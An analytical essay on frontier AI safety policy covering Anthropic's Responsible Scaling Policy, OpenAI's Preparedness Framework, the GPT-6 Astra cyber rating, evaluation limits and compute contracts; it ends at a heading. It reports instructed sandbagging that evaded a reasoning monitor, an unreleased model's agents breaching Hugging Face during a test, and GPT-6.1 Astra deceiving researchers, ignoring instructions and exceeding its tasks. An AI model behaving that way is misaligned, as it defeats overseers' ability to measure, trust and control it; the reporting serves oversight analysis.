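The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched more dangerous abilities with stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Classifying a model at a higher level therefore required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place or pause.

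A year later, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy listed "capability thresholds" that would trigger an upgrade in safeguards (Anthropic 2024). Existing models needed only the ASL-2 standard. ASL-3 was for models with riskier abilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or doing AI research autonomously.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The policy had called for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict a model's abilities that far ahead with its methods. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six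 months so that staff would not have to rush them.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the higher one was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". To define "dramatic", Anthropic referred in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out that this was still ambiguous, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress. That is harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

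| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Capability thresholds; tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop certain insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite with risk reports and a safety roadmap; no general commitment to pause |
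| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company argued that the world may end up less safe if one careful developer pauses while others carry on. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". The safety levels that once organised the policy are now covered in an appendix of notes.

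Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, a freedom any company has with or without a policy.

### When Anthropic could not tell

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first of its models to have them, although it had not established that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the higher standard applied to any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one.

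The burden of proof can affect how early a company adds safeguards. Suppose that the threshold is a score of 80 on some test, that scores are accurate to within 15 points, and that successive models score 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95. A company that adds safeguards only once it has proved a model dangerous must wait for the score of 95, the first that guarantees a true score of at least 80. A company that must first prove a model safe has to add them three models earlier, at 65, because the true score could be as high as 80.

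If the test were accurate to within 5 points, the two companies would act at 85 and 75, only one model apart. A developer that finds the safeguards expensive therefore has a reason to improve its tests, since a better test can show that a model doesn't need them yet.

This is a good answer to the hindsight argument. Anthropic only had to notice that it could no longer give an assurance it had given about earlier models, which it could do before releasing Opus 4. It did not have to know what people would do with the model, or even exactly how capable the model was.

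Anthropic could also adopt the higher class because the safeguards were ready. In October 2024 it described plans for four layers of protection against misuse: controls on who could have looser safeguards, automatic filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring for suspicious patterns, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began implementing the standard when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require it. Without that work, classing Opus 4 as too close to call would have caused a long delay, and the staff interpreting the tests would have been under much more pressure to find it safely below the threshold.

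We don't know whether the concern about Opus 4 was a false alarm. The lack of a known disaster is even weaker evidence of that than it was for GPT-2, because Anthropic's precautions were much stronger than OpenAI's in 2019.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release, which was the first that had to meet it. The standard had been meant to protect a model's weights from most thieves, with an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy to except sophisticated insiders generally, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It called the revision minor, and the change is consistent with the stated purpose of ASL-3, which is to resist sophisticated attackers other than states.

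Putting uncertain cases in the higher class works well only while there are few of them. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold for AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than rely on that judgement alone. Anthropic was now doing much of the study that the higher class would have required, regardless of how it classified the model.

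Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced risk reports covering all of the company's deployed models. Like an agency's five-year budget projection, these reports can be produced without anyone first recognising a particular decision as fundamental. They require a lot of resources, but a developer that releases only a few major models a year has enough to study each one.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

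OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies for tracking only if, among other things, OpenAI can measure it, people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The criteria therefore include reversibility, which Hogwood and Gunn had wanted officials to ask about.

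OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of ability. A High ability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards against it before releasing the model. A Critical ability creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent", so OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

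OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "incremental updates" whose abilities improve unexpectedly, and existing models when OpenAI significantly changes how people can use them. OpenAI therefore can't avoid a full assessment by calling a model an update, although someone still has to notice the unexpected improvement. Automated tests serve as a first, quick check. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then decides whether to investigate further and recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top management can accept or reject.

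OpenAI and Anthropic set different capability thresholds for AI research. Both are defensible, but neither is a natural boundary. By one of OpenAI's two measures, self-improvement becomes Critical when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. A model that tripled the pace would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

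### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was already running a new model, Astra, internally when the model's test results improved sharply in early August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted on that possibility. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements.

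| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out the Critical level and pauses some internal use |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports that many Astra workloads are still on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 December | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its test results |

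The formal rating came two days before the release, but OpenAI had been acting on the possibility for almost four weeks. The rating came later relative to internal use. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began requiring monitoring of all Astra's tool use only on 7 August. Before that, the requirement covered only training and evaluations. A test can't detect an ability before the model has it, so some use without the right safeguards is hard to avoid. More frequent testing during training would shorten that period.

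OpenAI's response was less strict than its 2025 framework, which required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still planning the update, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a rewrite in progress. Meanwhile, some Astra training continued under the new controls.

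OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that the work it allowed to continue met its new requirements, many of which it had described in August. But it did not publish the safeguards a Critical model needs until *Path to Astra* (2026), the post in which it announced the rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. By then, its definition of a Critical model had been public for more than sixteen months. Anthropic had been more specific about its ASL-3 protections seven months before it needed them.

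The evidence for the rating was strong but did not fit the definition exactly, because it covered two targets and the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model without giving it any ideas. Astra broke out of a web browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

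Tests by an outside laboratory, Irregular, gave mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. On a strict reading of the definition, Astra could have stayed at High. OpenAI chose the higher class despite its commercial interest in the lower one, as one would want when the case is in doubt.

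In December, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, provided more evidence from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, as did its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rated Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

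AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. The results mainly concern the second part of the definition, a complete attack on a hardened target. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results help classify the models but don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

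This outside check on OpenAI's judgement is valuable, but it came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. If AISI had instead found that OpenAI had rated the model too low, customers would already have been using it for that long.

That summer, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks as a result. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time. The breach shows that a model below the Critical threshold can cause a serious incident, in this case during the kind of test that developers use to find dangerous models. It does not prove that the threshold was too high, because the breach was far smaller than the harms the framework is meant to prevent.

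### Tests that models outgrow

Both policies answer much of the circularity charge. Etzioni's critics wanted criteria for recognising a fundamental decision, and Anthropic and OpenAI published such criteria before the decisions arose. The criteria concern what a model can do, which testers can examine before a release, rather than what eventually happens. This works only if the tests continue to measure what the model can do.

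Models soon score near the maximum on the tests used to assess them. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests it had used to identify High models because recent models did too well on them. Astra then scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a newer test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws into working attacks. It may have remembered some of the answers. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another from a later year, and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra also did much better than its predecessor on that test.

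Outgrown tests are less of a problem for a rule that puts uncertain cases in the higher class. If every new model gets full marks, the test can't show that any of them is safe, so the rule puts them all in the higher class. This protects against missing a dangerous model, but the test no longer distinguishes between models. AISI faced the same difficulty as a builder of tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy after a model beat its earlier network in April, and expected the new one to last "for a lot longer".

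A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to ability. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High biological ability. But the model had refused to answer many of the questions. Counting every refusal as correct added 16 questions to its score and raised it to 90 per cent, so whether Astra passed the threshold depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper limit.

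A low score can be misleading in other ways too. OpenAI used a protein-binding test to look for Critical biological ability and set the warning level at 30 per cent. The model had to find the true binder among five candidates without being told that there was only one. Astra scored zero and its predecessor 7.6 per cent, although someone who knew that there was only one binder could score 20 per cent by guessing. Some earlier versions of Astra had worked out that there was only one from a label accidentally left in the test's computer environment. OpenAI has retired the test.

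More seriously, a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same, but a monitor that read its written reasoning caught nearly every case. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

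Astra was following instructions in these experiments, and OpenAI did not report that it sandbags on its own initiative. The results still cast much more doubt on low scores than on high ones, because a model can pretend to be unable to break into a browser but can't fake a working attack. The possibility of sandbagging therefore doesn't undermine the Critical rating in cybersecurity, but it makes OpenAI's findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement less certain. In self-improvement, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which was below the warning level but close enough to leave doubt.

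A strict reader of Anthropic's old rule might say that once models can sandbag undetectably, a company can never show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. That would put every advanced model in the highest class. Companies can avoid this conclusion by gathering other evidence, for example by training a version of the model to perform as well as it can, or by observing the model in ordinary work. The classification then depends on a broad judgement about the model that includes more than its test score.

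### Rewriting the criteria

The companies defend their revisions mainly by saying that they are learning. Anthropic concluded after the first year of its policy that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them. OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2025, adding that faster releases required tests it could run more often. It would be odd to hold either company forever to a 2023 threshold that its own staff had found unclear. Several revisions also made the rules more demanding. Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and gave an oversight body more power over outside reviews, while OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category.

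Critics object that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, which the original version did. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI had already argued in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts this for milder forms of persuasion. But it argues that no society could cope with persuasion at the level OpenAI had originally called Critical, and that a company should track such risks "long before they become problems".

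The critic has the stronger argument. Monitoring an ability takes much less effort than acting on it, and a wide-angle camera is meant to watch places where nothing has happened yet. Because OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, the framework could not flag that ability, however persuasive a later model became.

Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and described the Critical one as sounding "extremely high". A model reached the Critical threshold within seventeen months. The commentary also warned that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it could automate their work. In that case, AI would reach a threshold based on automation only after the danger had grown.

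Competition is another reason for revision. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its own. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other company. These conditions limit OpenAI's discretion, but the required safeguards still depend partly on what a competitor does, which nobody can specify in advance. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has the same effect. Each company can reasonably say that its own restraint would achieve little, but if they all make this argument, their commitments won't bind any of them.

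*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written just after the release of Opus 4, points out that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. California has since partly changed this with SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to give reasons for any material change. This makes it harder to abandon a threshold quietly, but developers still choose their own thresholds.

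It also matters who applies the criteria inside the company. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

A company could revise its standards as it learns and still bind itself more tightly than Anthropic or OpenAI does now. It could apply a stricter standard immediately, but a looser one only to models whose training begins after the change. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have decided that insider theft was too hard to prevent, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the older standard. The rule would not have protected the commitment to pause, because a company could still drop it for all future models. Preventing that would require someone outside the company with the power to reject the change.

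## Spending commitments to larger AI models

A developer has to agree to pay for computing long before it has a model to test. When it commits, it can forecast quite well how much better the model will be at predicting text. But the decision's importance depends mostly on what else the model will be able to do, which the developer can forecast less well.

### The bet on larger language models

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft (2019) announced a multiyear partnership to build a computing platform and "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the platform "will scale to AGI" and that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider.

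Neither company described the investment as a routine purchase, but OpenAI presented it as part of a trend in which AI had made a large advance every year since 2012. Companies have an incentive to sound ambitious when they announce an investment, so the wording is weak evidence of how the people involved classified the decision.

The size of the investment is not much help either. It matched the capital OpenAI started with in 2015, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019), but was less than 1 per cent of Microsoft's revenue that year. A test based on size would therefore have classed the contract as fundamental for OpenAI but not for Microsoft. The exclusivity clause was a better clue, and it was public on the day. It committed OpenAI to using Microsoft's computers for later models, whatever those cost. In October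 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

The companies had named AGI as their goal but had not committed to reaching it through larger language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the case for larger models in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how a model's errors decrease as the model, its training data and its training compute grow. The abstract lists measurements and does not announce a new direction, but it does include advice on spending, which is to train "very large models on a relatively modest amount of data" and stop well before they have finished improving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the formula: the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount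 of data to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data.

OpenAI acted on this. GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that May, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that this is close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommended. The design was almost unchanged from GPT-2, so GPT-3 was a small step in Lindblom's sense. But making a model a hundred times larger because of a trend on a graph is a bet, and OpenAI's use of its computers is better evidence of that than its press releases.

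An incrementalist could argue that GPT-3 was partly the result of incremental decisions. Brown and colleagues trained it in eight sizes, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and OpenAI could have stopped if the small models had not improved with size as expected. A language model, unlike a Moon landing, can be tried at a small scale first, so OpenAI could test much of the bet cheaply.

### Ten times the compute

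Kaplan and colleagues could forecast a quantity called the loss. To calculate it, one gives the model some text and records the probability the model assigned to each token before seeing that token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that predicted every token correctly and with complete certainty would have a loss of zero.

The paper found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer divides the compute well between size and data:

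L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 10 per cent, its loss is 2.30. Ten times the compute would lower that loss to 2.05 and raise the typical probability to about 13 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

Some of the trends in the paper held across more than seven orders of magnitude, an unusually long range for an empirical rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, nevertheless advises treating such a power law as a local description, because the slope differs between experimental settings. It also adds a floor below which the loss can't fall. The power law then applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, so ten times the compute would reduce the total loss by less than 11 per cent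 if the exponent stayed the same.

The advice on spending was partly wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase training data about as fast as model size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that following this rule reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

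That mistake was expensive but easy to correct, since the chips that train a huge model on a little text can also train a smaller model on more text. A company that signed a long contract for computing power in 2020 could still have used that power after the theory changed.

### From loss to abilities

GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size is 0.076, so with enough data the forecast would have been

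117^(−0.076) ≈ 0.70,

or 30 per cent less loss. Nobody could have read off from that number that GPT-3 would be able to add. Yet when Brown and colleagues gave it a few examples, it got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, managed fewer than 10 per cent.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

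Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model earns a point only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, its chance of earning the point is the accuracy of a single step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Someone who had measured single steps would have expected the improvement.

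This explains many of the graphs well, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to classify a decision. A customer who wants the right sum needs all ten steps to be correct, and so does a criminal who wants a working cyberattack, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. Measuring single steps also requires someone to have thought of the ability beforehand and found a way to divide it into steps.

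Forecasts of particular abilities have had mixed success. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately forecast the model's final loss from far smaller training runs. It had also forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but said that other abilities remained hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results on many tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern.

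Developers' behaviour in 2026 suggests they don't rely on such forecasts for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls on Astra only after the model's cybersecurity results had improved. The company may have had a private forecast, but if it had been confident in that forecast, it would probably have tightened the controls sooner.

A developer can still classify a large training run in advance by asking whether it goes well beyond the scale at which anyone has tested a model. If it does, nobody can rule out important new abilities, and the run deserves a full study whether or not they appear. This applies Anthropic's rule for uncertain cases before training instead of before release. Few runs a year would qualify, so the false alarms would be manageable. But a developer can apply the rule only to a particular model, and the largest spending commitments are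 now for computing capacity that a company may use for models nobody has designed yet.

### What the contracts fix

Four of the ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. In November 2026 the company disclosed future commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a filing for its planned public offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests one motive for these commitments, that computing currently costs Anthropic much more under short contracts than under long ones.

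An amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion over a full year, which is slightly less than the first year's payments. After that the payments average

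($451.6 billion − $70.7 billion) ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

until 2031. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it is in no immediate trouble, but it has committed itself to growing.

The contracts fix how much Anthropic must pay and roughly how much capacity it will get, but they don't oblige it to train larger models. It could use the same chips to train many small models, answer customers' requests or test safeguards.

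Exit terms vary widely. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes four of the largest contracts as they stood in the October filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
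| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceX deal is nominally the largest of the four, but Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, the deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month, so the notice period would cost about $9.3 billion, less than a tenth of the headline figure. SpaceX can also give notice, and Anthropic could then lose that capacity when it needed it.

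Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, agreements worth $213.8 billion include termination rights or depend on conditions that have not yet been met, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). About three-quarters of the total has neither. Some of the conditions are outside Anthropic's control, such as whether a supplier can raise money or get a permit.

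Outsiders can read Anthropic's terms because it has filed to sell shares. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI and, on the same basis, $671.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI has made no such filing and most of its cancellation terms are secret, so outsiders would have to guess how firmly it is committed.

### Reselling what one can't cancel

A company that can't cancel a contract may still be able to rent the computers to someone else. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, rents huge amounts of capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a July 2026 Bloomberg report that Meta was building a business to sell its spare computing capacity.

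Smaller companies have begun doing the same. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* (The Information, December 2026), brokers describe start-ups quietly trying to offload rented capacity. Faisal (2026) adds in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that prices for multi-year rentals are falling.

How much a company can recover by reselling capacity depends on why it wants to leave. If its own product has failed while demand elsewhere is strong, it may recover most of the money. If the whole industry has concluded that larger models aren't worth their cost, every developer will be selling at once. Exit is therefore hardest when reconsidering the direction would matter most. A developer that owed $10 billion a year for capacity it no longer wanted would lose $1 billion a year if it resold at 90 per cent of the original price, and $7 billion at 30 per cent.

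### Size, exit and effect

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that about $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The companies count commitments differently, and some of the money is for things unrelated to AI, such as content deals at Amazon and Alphabet. The total is a useful measure of size, but it combines short-term orders with decades of rent and does not measure how much of either would change what AI can do.

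A commitment's financial size, difficulty of exit and effect on AI's course are separate properties, so it can rank high on one and low on another.

| Commitment | Financial size | Difficulty of exit | Effect on AI's course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI | $1 billion | Moderate, because of the exclusive partnership | Large |
| Training GPT-3 | Probably a few million dollars of computing | Low, since OpenAI could have trained nothing larger afterwards | Large |
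| Anthropic's SpaceX contract | Up to $120.5 billion | Low from early 2027 | Probably small |
| Anthropic's Amazon contract | At least $110 billion | High | Uncertain |

The SpaceX contract ranks low on effect because the chips belong to a company that was already renting capacity to Google. If Anthropic had not taken them, another developer probably would have. That might have changed which company had the best model in 2027, but the world would have had about the same amount of computing for AI. The Amazon contract is harder to judge because a promise of payment until 2036 may persuade Amazon to build data centres it would not otherwise build.

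The last column also differs from the other two because people can fill it in only later. The parties know the price and the terms of exit on the day they sign, but rating GPT-3's effect as large requires knowing what came after it, and perhaps assuming that no other lab would soon have tried the same thing. In 2020 OpenAI could have known only that it was testing whether making models larger would keep improving them, and that a positive result would give it and everyone else a reason to spend far more. It therefore had reason to expect a large effect but could not yet measure one.

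### Contracts that follow an earlier decision

One can argue that none of the recent contracts is fundamental, because the AI companies chose their direction around 2020 and are carrying out that choice with each new data centre. The United States similarly carried out its decision to fight in Korea through its defence budgets after 1953. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, spoke of the spending in this way in October 2026, when she told analysts that Meta expected to "continue investing aggressively". On this view, even a $100 billion contract is incremental if the company would otherwise have signed a similar one with somebody else.

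The argument is right about direction, since it would be hard to find a company that first came to believe in scale when it signed a contract in 2026. But Etzioni's definition also covers decisions that set the context for later ones, and the contracts do that by making it expensive to change course. In 2020 OpenAI could have given up on larger language models and lost little beyond what it had already spent. If Anthropic gave up on them now, it would still owe Amazon money until 2036.

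The payments also affect decisions that have nothing to do with model size. Anthropic warned in its filing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A company in that position has a stronger reason to release a profitable model promptly, and any delay would cost it more.

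Each contract may add only a little to this pressure, so a company that studies them one at a time could correctly class every one as incremental, as with the agency whose budget grew by 10 per cent a year. A better rule would be to calculate, before signing each contract, what the company would owe in total if it decided a year later to stop training larger models. Its lawyers and accountants could estimate this fairly well without predicting anything about AI. The amount would be about $9 billion for the SpaceX contract alone, and could be most of the $110 billion for the Amazon contract, less whatever Anthropic could recover by using or reselling the capacity.

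## Release, delay and internal use of AI models in 2026

Between late September and the end of November 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model and the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of one. Anthropic postponed its next large training run and adopted an experimental waiting period before using new models in its own research. Most of the consequences of these four decisions are still unknown, so anyone who classifies them as fundamental or incremental now has little more information than the people who made them had.

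### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which had fallen slightly short of its safety standard, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that month that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, attributed the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model also ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

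The model was supposed to improve most at tasks it does without human help, where such behaviour could do the most damage because nobody checks each step. The capability levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have settled the matter, since they concern what a model can do, and OpenAI held this model back because of how it behaved.

On present evidence, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was an incremental decision. OpenAI still has the weights and could retrain or release the model at any time. Customers waited until November for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and competitors had a little longer to catch up. The classification should change if OpenAI keeps cancelling models for the same reason, because the September decision would then look like the start of a policy. It should also change if OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 Astra to help build the next model, which cancelling the release would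 not by itself have prevented.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

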